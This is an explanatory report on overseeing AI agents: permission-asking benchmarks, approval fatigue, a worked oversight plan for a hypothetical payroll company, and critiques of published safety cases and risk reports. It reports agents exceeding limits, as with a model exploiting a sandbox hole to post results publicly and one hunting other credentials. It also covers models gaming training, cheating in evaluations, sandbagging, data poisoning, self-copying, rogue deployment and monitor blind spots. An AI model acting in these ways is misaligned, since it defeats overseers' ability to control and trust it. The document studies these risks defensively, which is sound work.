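In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In one pair, a user wants generated files cleaned up, and the agent can either move a thumbnail to the trash or delete it permanently. The table compares some of the models' choices with the majority view of three computer-science students.

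| Model | Acted when the students would not have | Held back when the students would have acted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |

The students were unanimous on only 79 scenarios, so some of these "errors" are reasonable disagreements. The models did act less often when an action was impossible to undo. The drop ranged from 17 to 63 percentage points depending on the model, although several of the paired scenarios also differed in other ways.

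More worryingly, every model stopped to ask less often when it did the task with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Some of this drop may be harmless, because the models with tools did not see the proposed action and could have chosen a safer one. But a developer who only asks a model whether it would check with the user could badly overestimate how often it will.

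Agents also fail to ask about missing facts. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. For example, an agent might have to count "quick" pit stops without knowing how short a quick stop is. The agent could ask a simulated colleague who knew the answers.

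When given all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three tries. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. On the software tasks, no model asked about more than 36% of the gaps in the information. Some agents never noticed a gap, while others recognised they were uncertain and carried on anyway.

The same multiplication that makes repeated risks dangerous applies here, because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of finding each gap, it will find all of them in a task with four gaps about 66% of the time. The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking relevant questions, and its improvement carried over between software and database work.

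Clear rules are a simpler remedy. When Pochampally gave three models written policies that settled each case, the models chose correctly at least 97% of the time. A company could list the actions that always need approval, though the list would have the same gaps as other fixed rules.

An agent that wants to do harm could ask sensible questions and still stay silent about the one action that matters. Requests for approval of dangerous actions therefore have to come from software that the agent can't bypass. Anthropic describes an agent that met a login error and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission. The agent was apparently just trying to finish its task, but a check that depended on it to ask would still have failed.

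### Do people answer carefully?

Asking people more often can also make their answers worse. As Anthropic's testers tired, the share of dangerous commands they stopped fell from about 17% to about 5%.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a session and one near the end is dangerous. If the agent asks a person about every action, and that person performs as the testers did, the chance of stopping the dangerous one is about 5%. If it asks only about the 20 most doubtful actions, and these include the dangerous one 70% of the time, the chance is about 12%. The shorter list is better as long as it includes the dangerous action at least 30% of the time. Both chances are far too low for an irreversible action.

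Many people choose not to be asked for approval at all. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most requests with its automated screen. It also reports that among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the screen. Users chose their mode, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work they did. Anthropic says the screen shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

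Approval requests are also a weaker kind of help than the theorems assume. The mentor in the theorems says what they would do, whereas a person using Claude Code sees the agent's proposed action and can just click "approve". Supplying an answer takes longer, but nobody can do it by reflex. The builder could have an engineer write down a mix before seeing the AI's choice. This would be manageable for 200 houses a year and would keep the engineer in practice, but it would be unworkable for an agent that runs thousands of commands a day.

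## Putting together an oversight plan

The overseers of an AI agent that runs thousands of commands a day don't have time to decide, case by case, what to check and when to stop it. They have to make most of these decisions before they switch the agent on.

A hypothetical company sells payroll software to 2,000 employers, and its coding agents make 1,000 changes a day to that software. Most changes go live on the company's own servers the same day. Every two weeks, the company releases a batch of changes to the login and payment code and to a small program that customers install on their own computers. It can't recall that program once customers have it. Reviewing one change takes an engineer half an hour and costs $50, so reviewing all of them would cost $1.5 million a month.

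The company has already restricted the agents' access and put its backups out of their reach, because these limits affect how much review it needs. It then has six decisions to make:

1. What will reviewers judge as one item?
2. Which actions will wait for approval?
3. How long will the company hold each release, and how long will it be able to reverse it?
4. Which records will it store, and for how long?
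5. When will it review old work again?
6. What finding will stop the agents?

The order matters because the early answers limit the later ones. The unit of review affects how soon reviewers can recognise a harm, and so how long a release has to wait. The company can lengthen a hold next year if it is too short, but it can't go back and record what the agents did this year.

### Units of review and approvals

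Banks have long dealt with people who split one large act into small ones. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at a time. A clerk who judged each deposit alone would find nothing wrong. Banks must therefore add together cash deposits they know the same person made on the same day, and they also look for patterns over longer periods.

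AI developers have similar reasons to look for links between separate actions. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, attackers have used customers' stolen accounts or keys for Anthropic's models to attack those same customers, and the company caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

The payroll company groups code changes by part of the program. Banks group deposits by customer, but grouping code changes by agent would work less well, because different agents can write changes that together cause a failure. The company's engineers audit a random 10% of individual changes. The company releases every two weeks, and before each release one engineer spends a week reading all the changes to the login and payment code together.

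Reviewing whole sessions is also useful, but the timing matters. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that reviews OpenAI's internal coding-agent sessions after they end and sends suspicious cases to people. The reviewer gets the whole sequence, but any irreversible action in it has already happened. The live monitor that Anthropic built after its models' break-ins acts earlier. If a model tries to leave its test environment, the monitor blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

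Actions such as publishing should wait for approval if their damage would become permanent before even the fastest review could finish. OpenAI told an internal model to share its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. The post revealed only a faster way to train a small language model, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to take back a secret.

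At the payroll company, a person must approve actions such as deleting live data, publishing a package or sending files to an outside server. About 20 come up each day, and spending 15 minutes on each costs the company $15,000 a month. The company keeps the list of actions that need approval short because people who approve requests all day get careless.

### Adding up small excesses of defects

The company's 100 daily audits normally find an average of two defects a day. If a new version of the agents' model doubled that average to four, a single day's count would not be enough to detect the change, because even at the normal rate the audits find four or more defects on about one day in seven.

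Factories have a tool for this problem, the cumulative sum or CUSUM. JMP's *CUSUM Control Charts* recommends it for small shifts and gradual drift. Each day, the company takes the number of defects found, subtracts a fixed reference value and adds the result to a running total. As StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* describes, the total starts again from zero whenever it would fall below zero. An alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold. In symbols,

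Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − v),

where S is the total, x is the day's count and v is the reference value. To tell a normal rate a from a raised rate b, the best reference value is

v = (b − a)/ln(b/a) = (4 − 2)/ln 2 ≈ 2.89.

This value comes from comparing how likely each day's count is under the two rates. If defects turn up independently, a day with x defects multiplies the odds of a doubled rate by 2ˣe⁻², so the odds rise when x is above 2.89 and fall when it is below. Each point on the total represents a doubling of the odds, so at a threshold of 10 the recent counts are about 1,000 times as likely under the doubled rate as under the normal one.

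Here is how the total might grow after the rate doubles:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total | 0.11 | 2.22 | 1.33 | 2.44 | 5.55 | 5.66 | 7.77 | 8.88 | 10.99 |

No single day looks alarming, but the total passes 10 on day nine. This is typical, because at four defects a day the total rises by 1.11 a day on average. At the normal defect rate, the total tends to fall by 0.89 a day, so it stays near zero.

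The next table compares this alarm with a simpler one that goes off when eight defects occur in a single day. The figures are approximate. Knoth's free software, *pois.cusum.arl*, calculates such averages for other rates and thresholds.

| Alarm goes off when | Average wait after the rate doubles | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The running total reaches 10 | 9 days | 18 years |
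| The running total reaches 7 | 7 days | 2 years |
| One day brings 8 or more defects | 20 days | 2.5 years |

The cumulative test is quicker and gives fewer false alarms. Since the audits cover a tenth of the changes, the doubling adds about 20 defects a day to the whole program. About 180 extra defects get in before the cumulative test raises an alarm, compared with about 400 before the one-day alarm goes off. The one-day alarm is better for sudden large jumps. If the count rises to 12 a day, the one-day alarm has a 91% chance of going off on the first day, while the cumulative test has a 42% chance if its total starts from zero. The company can run both, since they use the same audits.

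Smaller rises are harder to detect. If the audits find 2.5 defects a day instead of two, the total still tends to fall, so it reaches 10 only by chance, which takes around eight months. By then the agents have added about 1,200 extra defects, far more than when the rate doubled. A second running total with a lower reference value would detect these rises sooner.

The company should also watch for falls in the number of defects found. StatTools notes that people can usually plot two totals, one for increases and one for decreases. If the audits start finding one defect a day instead of two, the agents may have improved, or tired reviewers may have stopped reading carefully. A total designed to detect this halving would reach 10 after about three weeks, and someone could then recheck a few of the audits.

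The cumulative test has two serious limits. It counts only the defects that reviewers recognise. If the agents add 20 planted flaws a day that all look like sound code, the count stays at two and the alarm doesn't go off. The test also detects only increases above the rate that was normal when the company set it up. The program as a whole normally gains about 20 defects a day, and if each costs $500, the company loses $300,000 a month without triggering an alarm.

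### Hold periods and rollback

Correction works only if feedback and response both come before the point of no return, or F + R < P. A hold gives people more time by delaying the start of the damage. Suppose the company holds a release for H days and keeps checking it throughout. If P now counts from the release, the test becomes F + R < H + P, so the hold has to satisfy

H > F + R − P.

An attacker could exploit a flaw in the installed program on its first day, so P is about zero. If the company's slowest test takes ten days to give a result (F) and a repair takes three (R), the hold has to be longer than 13 days, so two weeks is just enough. F and R should be the longest times the company wants to be covered for, not averages.

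Holding a release is useful only if the feedback can arrive during the hold. Tests, audits and searches for flaws can happen before anyone uses the program, but customer complaints come only after release. If a fault shows up only when an employer pays its staff at the end of the month, holding the release for two weeks only delays the fault.

For faults of this kind, software companies use a staged release, in which they give the new version to a few users, wait, and then give it to more. The payroll company could start with 20 employers and wait until they had all been through a payday before giving the version to the other 1,980. Those 20 would be exposed to any faults first, so the company should choose employers that agree to the risk and can check their own payroll.

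A small first stage will usually miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one employer in 200, a group of 20 has only about a 10% chance of including an affected employer. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 600 employers, nearly a third of all the customers. Staged release therefore suits faults that affect many users, or rare faults that do little harm each time.

Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, delays the point of no return instead. After the defect rate doubles, the cumulative alarm takes nine days on average to go off, but about 5% of the time it takes more than 20 days. If engineers then need two days to find and remove the bad changes, the company must be able to reverse at least 22 days of work. It chooses 30 days to leave some margin.

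To be able to roll back a change, the company has to save more than the old code. Suppose an agent's change would delete a column from the payroll database. The old version of the software may not run without that column, so the company hides it and deletes it only after 30 days. These precautions and the staged releases cost an assumed $20,000 a month. Rollback also gets harder as later changes build on earlier ones, and it doesn't recover wages that the software has already paid to the wrong people. Changes to payments therefore need checks before release, even though the company can reverse the code.

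Anthropic gives an example of rollback during training. In February 2026, its staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that it was learning to game its training, went back to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training tasks. They lost three days of training. Without that copy, Anthropic would have had to train the habit away or start again from much further back.

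### Records and repeated review

The payroll company stores every change, the version of the model that wrote it, the agent's full session, the name of anyone who approved the change and everything the monitors flagged. It keeps these records for two years because several of the 2026 incidents took months to discover. Agents can't write to the store, and turning off a monitor doesn't stop the recording. In April 2026, Anthropic said it logs all its models' work in reinforcement learning and most of it in evaluations. Staff can therefore investigate later, as long as nobody has tampered with the logs.

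Storing the records is cheap, say $2,000 a month, but they can contain private data. Anthropic's planned 30-day retention will apply even to customers who had chosen to have nothing stored, and some of them may leave. The payroll company can reduce the privacy risk by having its agents work on invented employees wherever possible.

The records let the company recheck old work whenever a better model comes out, so it can find more vulnerabilities over time. Suppose a search before release finds 20% of planted vulnerabilities. Every four months, the company then searches all the stored work with a newer model, which finds 30% of those that earlier models missed.

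| Attack comes after | Found in time with one search before release | Found in time with a new search every four months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 20% |
| 5 months | 20% | 44% |
| 13 months | 20% | 73% |
| 25 months | 20% | 91% |

These rates are invented and depend on each round using a new model. Repeated review does not prevent someone from exploiting a flaw before the next round.

False alarms can cost more than the search. After two years the store holds 730,000 changes. If a model reads each one for 10 cents, a round costs $73,000. Anthropic reported that the more thorough of its two monitors flagged about 1% of ordinary internal traffic. At that rate, a round would produce 7,300 flags, and engineers' time to check them would cost $365,000. Anthropic's second filter removes 95% of its monitor's flags. With a similar filter, engineers would check 365 flags for about $18,000,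 and three rounds a year would cost about $23,000 a month for searching and checking combined.

The filter also misses some incidents. When Anthropic mixed five records of simulated bad behaviour into a day's traffic, only four reached the final stage. The monitor also flagged two real incidents in which Mythos Preview had accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs, but the filter dropped both, probably because it was selecting for more dangerous plans. The payroll company should therefore store the discarded flags too, so that a newer model can review them first in the next round.

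When a review finds a bad action, the company should search for similar ones. Anthropic says it expects to reverse the effects of a bad action, look for similar actions and reverse those as well. This search can flag actions on much weaker suspicion than the first review did, because engineers now know what to look for.

### What stops the agents

A finding is of little use if people then argue for a week about whether it is serious. The payroll company writes down its stopping rules in advance:

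- If an agent clearly plants a flaw or hides what it has done, every agent that uses the same model stops, and engineers recheck that model's work on the login and payment code.
- If the cumulative test sounds an alarm, nothing new goes into use until someone finds the cause. The agents can keep working in a sandbox.
- If a monitor or its record is missing for more than an hour, the agents it covers pause until it is back.
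- If more than two days' worth of audits or flags are waiting for a person, the company adds no agents and cuts the number of changes until reviewers catch up.

Anthropic faced a situation like the last one in spring 2026, when it was producing training environments, the simulated tasks its models learn from, faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and required staff to recertify every repaired environment. During the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

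A stopping rule can fail if people explain away the finding that should trigger it. Anthropic found that its human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training longer than necessary. At the payroll company, a second engineer has to agree before anyone dismisses a serious flag, and the random audits include some dismissed flags.

The company also needs a rule for restarting a system it has paused. Before OpenAI restored limited access to its long-running model, it replayed past cases and built new tests from the failures it had seen. OpenAI cautions that a replay may not reproduce the original behaviour, so a single clean replay is weak evidence. If an agent repeats a bad action in 30% of replays, a single replay has a 70% chance of looking fine, but five replays will show the action at least once about 83% of the time.

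Stopping delays other work, so people are tempted to restart early. When Anthropic decided in April that its security was falling behind, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Teams returned to their old work only after meeting exit criteria the company had set for them.

### What the whole plan costs and catches

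| Part of the plan | Monthly cost | What it can catch | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits and the cumulative test | $150,000 | Medium-stakes errors that become more frequent | The normal defect rate, and defects that reviewers don't recognise |
| Login and payment code reviewed as one item | $8,000 | Joint failures within that code | Pieces in parts of the program that nobody connects |
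| Approval before irreversible actions | $15,000 | Damage that would be permanent at once | Dangerous actions missing from the list, and careless approvals |
| Holds, staged releases and rollback | $20,000, plus delays | Damage with feedback that comes within the hold or the 30 days | Slower feedback, and effects outside the software |
| Records and repeated review | $25,000 | Planted vulnerabilities, and joint failures that earlier reviews missed | Flaws that someone exploits before the next round |

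The total is $218,000 a month, about 15% of the cost of reviewing every change.

The parts protect the company less than the table suggests if they miss the same problems, as can happen with a screen and the agent it checks. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate that ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in one in ten cases if they always failed together. The company can estimate the overlap by planting flaws in a copy of the code and comparing which ones each reviewer finds.

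The budget could also be better balanced. Random audits take more than two-thirds of the money, although they are weak against joint failures and planted vulnerabilities. Auditing 5% of changes instead of 10% would save $75,000 a month. The cumulative test would then take about 18 days to detect a doubled defect rate, and the extra 180 defects would cost about $90,000 each time the rate doubled. The company would save money if that happened fewer than ten times a year. The $75,000 would pay for about 18 more engineer-weeks a month, enough to review many other parts of the program, each as a whole.

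## How published safety arguments handle hybrid failures

A budget like the payroll company's shows what each check costs and what it might catch, but not whether the checks together are enough. A safety case is meant to show that they are. It is a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given use.

A safety case can handle both concentrated and diffuse failures well and still omit those in between. Readers can find this gap by checking how many bad actions a disaster is assumed to require, whether errors that fall short of disaster count, whether anyone evaluates actions together, and how long people would have before the damage became permanent. UK AISI's safety case sketch for a future research system and Anthropic's risk reports on its existing models differ on all four points.

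### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines an argument that an AI slightly more capable than people could do research inside an AI company without sabotaging it. The argument is only a sketch because much of the evidence would have to come from future research.

The company would run two copies of the system. One advises staff and can't run code. The other, the agent, works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send the agent a question, and it spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The main argument covers only the agent.

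Developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. Developers hope that people who couldn't find a flaw themselves will recognise it once an opponent points it out.

The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to debate about as well as it can, so neither side could gain much by changing its strategy.
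2. A system that debates this well is wrong in at most a small share of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with an error rate of ε.

The first claim fails if the system deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. Nobody knows how to reliably rule this out.

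For the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an infeasible procedure in which judges consider every argument and counterargument. A real debate follows only one path through these arguments, so developers would have to prove that it reaches nearly the same answers. They would also have to show that the judges are mostly right.

The third claim relies on debating every answer and action and retraining at regular intervals. The company also runs several debates on each finished paper and uses the paper only if it passes them all, though repetition gives little protection against the kinds of flaws that debate can't expose.

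Buhl and colleagues say the argument is not strong with current techniques. Even if developers proved the first three claims, the fourth would still depend on where the company used the system.

#### Why internal research counts as low-stakes

Unless the agent escapes, it can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data centre. The resets limit how many actions it can coordinate, and debate should stop many of the bad ones. The questions also exclude value judgements, on which human judges may be more biased. Buhl and colleagues therefore think this is plausibly a low-stakes setting in Christiano's sense.

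They support the fourth claim by counting bad actions. They assume that every error does as much harm as one chosen by a skilled enemy, then argue that sabotaging research would take at least Z bad actions and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run.

They don't give numbers, but suppose a run has 1,000 actions, 1% of them are bad, and sabotage requires 30 bad actions. The agent would then take 10 bad actions on average. If errors are independent, the chance of it taking 30 or more is less than one in a million.

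This calculation depends heavily on the resets. Three runs would contain about 30 bad actions, so an agent that could continue a plan from one run to the next would soon have enough. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets. Separate runs might also coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying system and could each work out the same plan.

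Errors also have to be spread fairly evenly. An average error rate of 1% over 1,000 runs would allow ten runs in which every action was bad, so the developer would need to limit the errors in each run as well as the average.

Buhl and colleagues also suggest a version that counts losses of any size. The limit on the total loss then becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is Christiano's bound, and the second is the loss from errors that remain after training. In the earlier example with a million decisions and a delay of ten, the first term is 1%. If ε′ is 1%, the second term is also 1%. Retraining ten times as quickly would cut the first term to 0.1% but leave the second unchanged. The second term grows in proportion to T, so the loss per decision no longer approaches zero as T increases.

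#### What the assumption leaves out

If a few actions can do unacceptable harm, the fourth claim fails by definition. The third fails too, because developers can't wait for a catastrophic error and then retrain. Buhl and colleagues don't expect the low-stakes assumption to hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems.

Buhl and colleagues' treatment of joint failures is also incomplete. They acknowledge in a footnote that debate may miss errors that look innocent individually but do harm together, and cite UK AISI's work on unexploitable search. A paper could mislead people through its framing without containing a false statement. An agent could also spread subtle sabotage over many papers. Buhl and colleagues expect the resets to reduce this risk, and also suggest looking for suspicious correlations between papers over long periods.

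But resetting the data centre doesn't undo the papers' effects on the researchers who read them, and those effects could build up. If 20 slightly misleading papers each make a weak safety method look a little better, the researchers may adopt it even though the agent remembers none of its earlier work. They would also choose their next questions based on the earlier answers.

Buhl and colleagues also leave open what should count as one action in the data centre, and both Z and ε depend on the answer.

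#### Ideas for high-stakes use

Buhl and colleagues hope to extend the argument to high-stakes settings in two ways, the first of which is to debate possible actions before the agent takes any of them. The agent would generate many candidates, giving the developer a chance to reject the bad ones. They think this might make the third claim hold, but not all of the fourth. Even if it cut the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, a run of 1,000 actions would still have about a 10% chance of including a bad one, which is far too high when a single bad action could be catastrophic.

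The second approach is to reuse the evidence for the first two claims. A tool that finds situations in which the system holds back during training might also find situations in which it would behave badly in use, and developers could then train the system on those before deployment. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that human judges make fewer errors where the consequences are severe, so the errors that get through would mostly be minor. This seems reasonable for honest mistakes, but an agent trying to do harm would look for the severe cases that judges still get wrong.

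### Anthropic's eight pathways

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk that the model's misaligned actions would substantially enable a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". It gave four general reasons:

1. Its training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals.
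2. Its tests had found no such goals.
3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from those tests.
4. The model had limited ability to reason without leaving readable text, and to carry out long, complex plans.

The company then considered eight ways sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely. It rated each by how often the model would have to act badly (frequency) and how difficult the hardest action would be (complexity). It also rated how much reassurance each mitigation provides. "Lack of propensity" means the model probably has no tendency to attempt the sabotage.

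| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of propensity | Monitoring and related safeguards | Other moderate or strong mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak | – |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | – |
| Code backdoors to help future misaligned models | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | Standard security defences |
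| Poisoning the training data of future models | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | – |
| Copying itself to an outside server and operating alone | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate | High odds of detection; limited stakes |
| Persistent rogue internal deployment | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak | – |
| Sabotage of research at other large AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate | – |
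| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak | Limited access and powers |

Frequency corresponds roughly to n, the number of bad actions in the audit formula. Low-frequency pathways resemble concentrated failures, and high-frequency ones diffuse failures. Anthropic rated two pathways as moderate-frequency, poisoned training data and a persistent rogue deployment.

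#### The two moderate-frequency pathways

A model that writes training data could poison it to give a later model harmful goals. It would need enough bad examples to change the later model, but each would have to be subtle and the total small enough to avoid an investigation. The failure is joint because no single example would cause the harm on its own.

Anthropic ran automatic filters on much of its training data, but not all of it, and staff checked samples by hand. The company expected to catch most attempts to add extremely harmful examples or large amounts of suspicious data, but said these checks could not rule out the risk. It relied more on the model's lack of propensity to make such attempts. Poisoning a later model would take more data than one conversation can produce, so a single episode of odd behaviour would not be enough.

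In a rogue internal deployment, the model starts a copy of itself on the company's computers with reduced safeguards. The launch could be quick, and even one success could have serious consequences. But the copy would have to keep working undetected while staff watched for unexplained use of expensive chips and the company added new safeguards. Anthropic counted copies that last less than a few days as targeted sabotage instead.

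By Anthropic's ratings, rogue deployment has the weakest support of the eight pathways. Monitoring for it is weak, and its only moderate mitigation is the model's lack of propensity. Every other pathway has either one strong mitigation or at least two moderate ones.

#### Many easy actions or a few hard ones

Anthropic argued that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe caused by a few acute acts of sabotage, because the model would need to take subtle, difficult steps without being caught. The company noted in a footnote that this argument doesn't directly cover "diffuse, simple misaligned actions". For these, it relied mainly on its first three general claims, which concern the model's goals and its ability to hide them.

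The main example is diffuse sandbagging, in which the model deliberately does safety research worse than it could. It might write buggy code, pursue unpromising ideas or spend too long on experiments. None of this is difficult, and the model might do it without writing out any reasoning that a monitor could read. Anthropic was not confident that it could detect sandbagging by looking for unusually poor work in particular research areas.

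The company estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for any one experiment or safeguard, because people still took part in all critical research. It expected this limit to weaken as AI did more of the research.

Neither argument applies well to a small or moderate number of easy actions. Two pieces of code that are unsafe only together may be simple to write, so the argument from difficulty is weak. Writing them also doesn't require a goal that the model pursues everywhere, since a goal that appeared during one long project could be enough. None of the eight pathways combines low or moderate frequency with low complexity. Anthropic argued that an especially useful backdoor would require strategic thinking, many attempts or both, but that may not be true of every harmful combination.

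#### Monitoring a tenth of prompts

An automated monitor retrospectively checked at least 10% of the prompts that most of Anthropic's staff gave to Claude Code. The monitoring did not cover some kinds of internal use or any use by outside customers. Anthropic had tested parts of the system but not the whole process. In April, Anthropic corrected its next risk assessment to make clear that its attempts to defeat the monitoring had covered only one key component.

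Suppose the monitor recognises 20% of the bad actions it checks. The audit formula then gives the following chances of catching at least one:

| Bad actions | 10% of actions checked | All actions checked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
| 5 | 10% | 67% |
| 50 | 64% | Over 99.9% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Checking every action helps most when a failure takes a handful or a few dozen bad actions. It would help much less with sandbagging or a joint failure, where the monitor may have almost no chance of recognising any one action as bad.

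Anthropic argued that it didn't need to catch most attempts, because a few clear cases could lead it to withdraw the model from important work, change the model, or monitor it much more closely. This is a good argument if the first discovery comes early enough.

#### A few days to respond

Anthropic expected most pathways to take at least a few days to become irreversible. It used this estimate in an argument about misalignment spreading between copies of the model. It reasoned that if a complex plan, or text that triggered bad behaviour, reached hundreds of copies in a few days, a person would probably see it and could stop the spread.

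In the test F + R < P, this makes P at least a few days for most pathways. Staff could plausibly meet that deadline when strange messages appear in channels they read, but they are less likely to when the harm leaves no such messages. Anthropic took about three months to discover the first break-in by its models during hacking tests. The fastest pathways take less than a few days, so people would need a check before the AI acts.

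### Reversible and irreversible threats

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk* (2026). The August edition covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. One reader's summary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic* (2026), lists the same eight pathways but describes a new structure for the argument about internal use, which now treats reversible threats, irreversible threats, and diffuse sandbagging separately.

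For reversible threats, the argument has four steps. A model trying to do harm would probably make several attempts. Many of those would happen where Anthropic monitors its models. The company would probably detect at least one, and would then probably prevent the catastrophe. For all four steps to hold 99% of the time, each would need about a 99.7% chance of holding given the ones before it.

Anthropic expects irreversible harm to come mainly from a model copying itself outside the company or running a rogue deployment inside it, and argues that the company would probably stop either one in time. It also argues that poor work from sandbagging is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself and that people might catch it. It considers external use less risky than internal use because customers probably use the models less often and with more caution.

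Separating threats by reversibility is useful because February's frequency ratings show how many chances people might get to notice a problem, but not how long they would have. However, a threat can become irreversible before anyone notices it, as a planted vulnerability does when someone exploits it. If someone exploits it after six months, the argument for reversible threats covers a company that searches its code monthly but may not cover one that searches yearly. The first step of the argument is also weak here, since an AI may need only one attempt to plant the flaw.

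In the reader's summary, Anthropic also breaks down the risk from each type of misalignment into roughly how likely the problem is, how much harm it could do and how likely people are to stop that harm. Problems that people have already seen are likely to occur, so the argument has to rest on how much harm they could do and whether people would stop it. For a severe hidden problem affecting a model's behaviour in general, Anthropic claims only that people are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, and relies mostly on such a problem being very unlikely.

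That in turn depends on a central claim that the models can't secretly undermine oversight. If they can, the lack of evidence for hidden misalignment is much less reassuring. The summary's writer was also unsatisfied with the argument that eight pathways are enough, because it seemed to amount to Anthropic having listed as many as it could think of.

The overall risk rating has worsened since then. In June 2026, a correction to the Mythos 5 documentation still gave the alignment risk as "very low". By the release of Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents in hacking tests. Those incidents don't obviously fit any of the eight pathways, so the list may be less complete than Anthropic hoped.

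### What METR's reviews found

METR reviewed two of Anthropic's earlier risk reports. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and was practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agrees that the risk was very low, both overall and for each of the pilot's nine pathways.

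Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but METR thought that recognising a test, or deciding not to mention a bad goal, might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, the model might have behaved well in tests without revealing why. METR also noted that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the complexity of targeted research sabotage and data poisoning, which could be much easier if a company takes few precautions.

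METR also thought the pilot paid too little attention to the risk of an AI steering safety research in the wrong direction. Anthropic had concentrated on slow work and broken code, but an AI could write excellent code for a project that isn't worth doing. This is similar to the problem of misleading papers in the debate sketch.

During the review, Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

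#### The review of Opus 4.6

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of February's risk report. METR again agreed with the overall rating, but said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR judged the third general claim, that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests, to be "uncertain". It thought the model could probably recognise many of the tests as artificial. It also knew of minor bad behaviour that the tests had missed, so there might have been more. While measuring the abilities of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, METR found that Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

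METR only "mostly" agreed with Anthropic about sandbagging, poisoned training data and government decisions, because Anthropic's arguments about these pathways relied on the alignment tests. These are also the three pathways for which Anthropic rated the lack of propensity as strong. METR's doubts therefore matter most for failures that involve many bad actions, while it accepted the arguments about failures that involve a few difficult actions.

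Those arguments have their own weakness, because they depend partly on the model's limited abilities. Anthropic surveyed 16 staff to judge those abilities, and none said in their final answer that Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher. But METR points out that five of them had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after the company followed up. METR didn't know whether they had felt pressured to change them.

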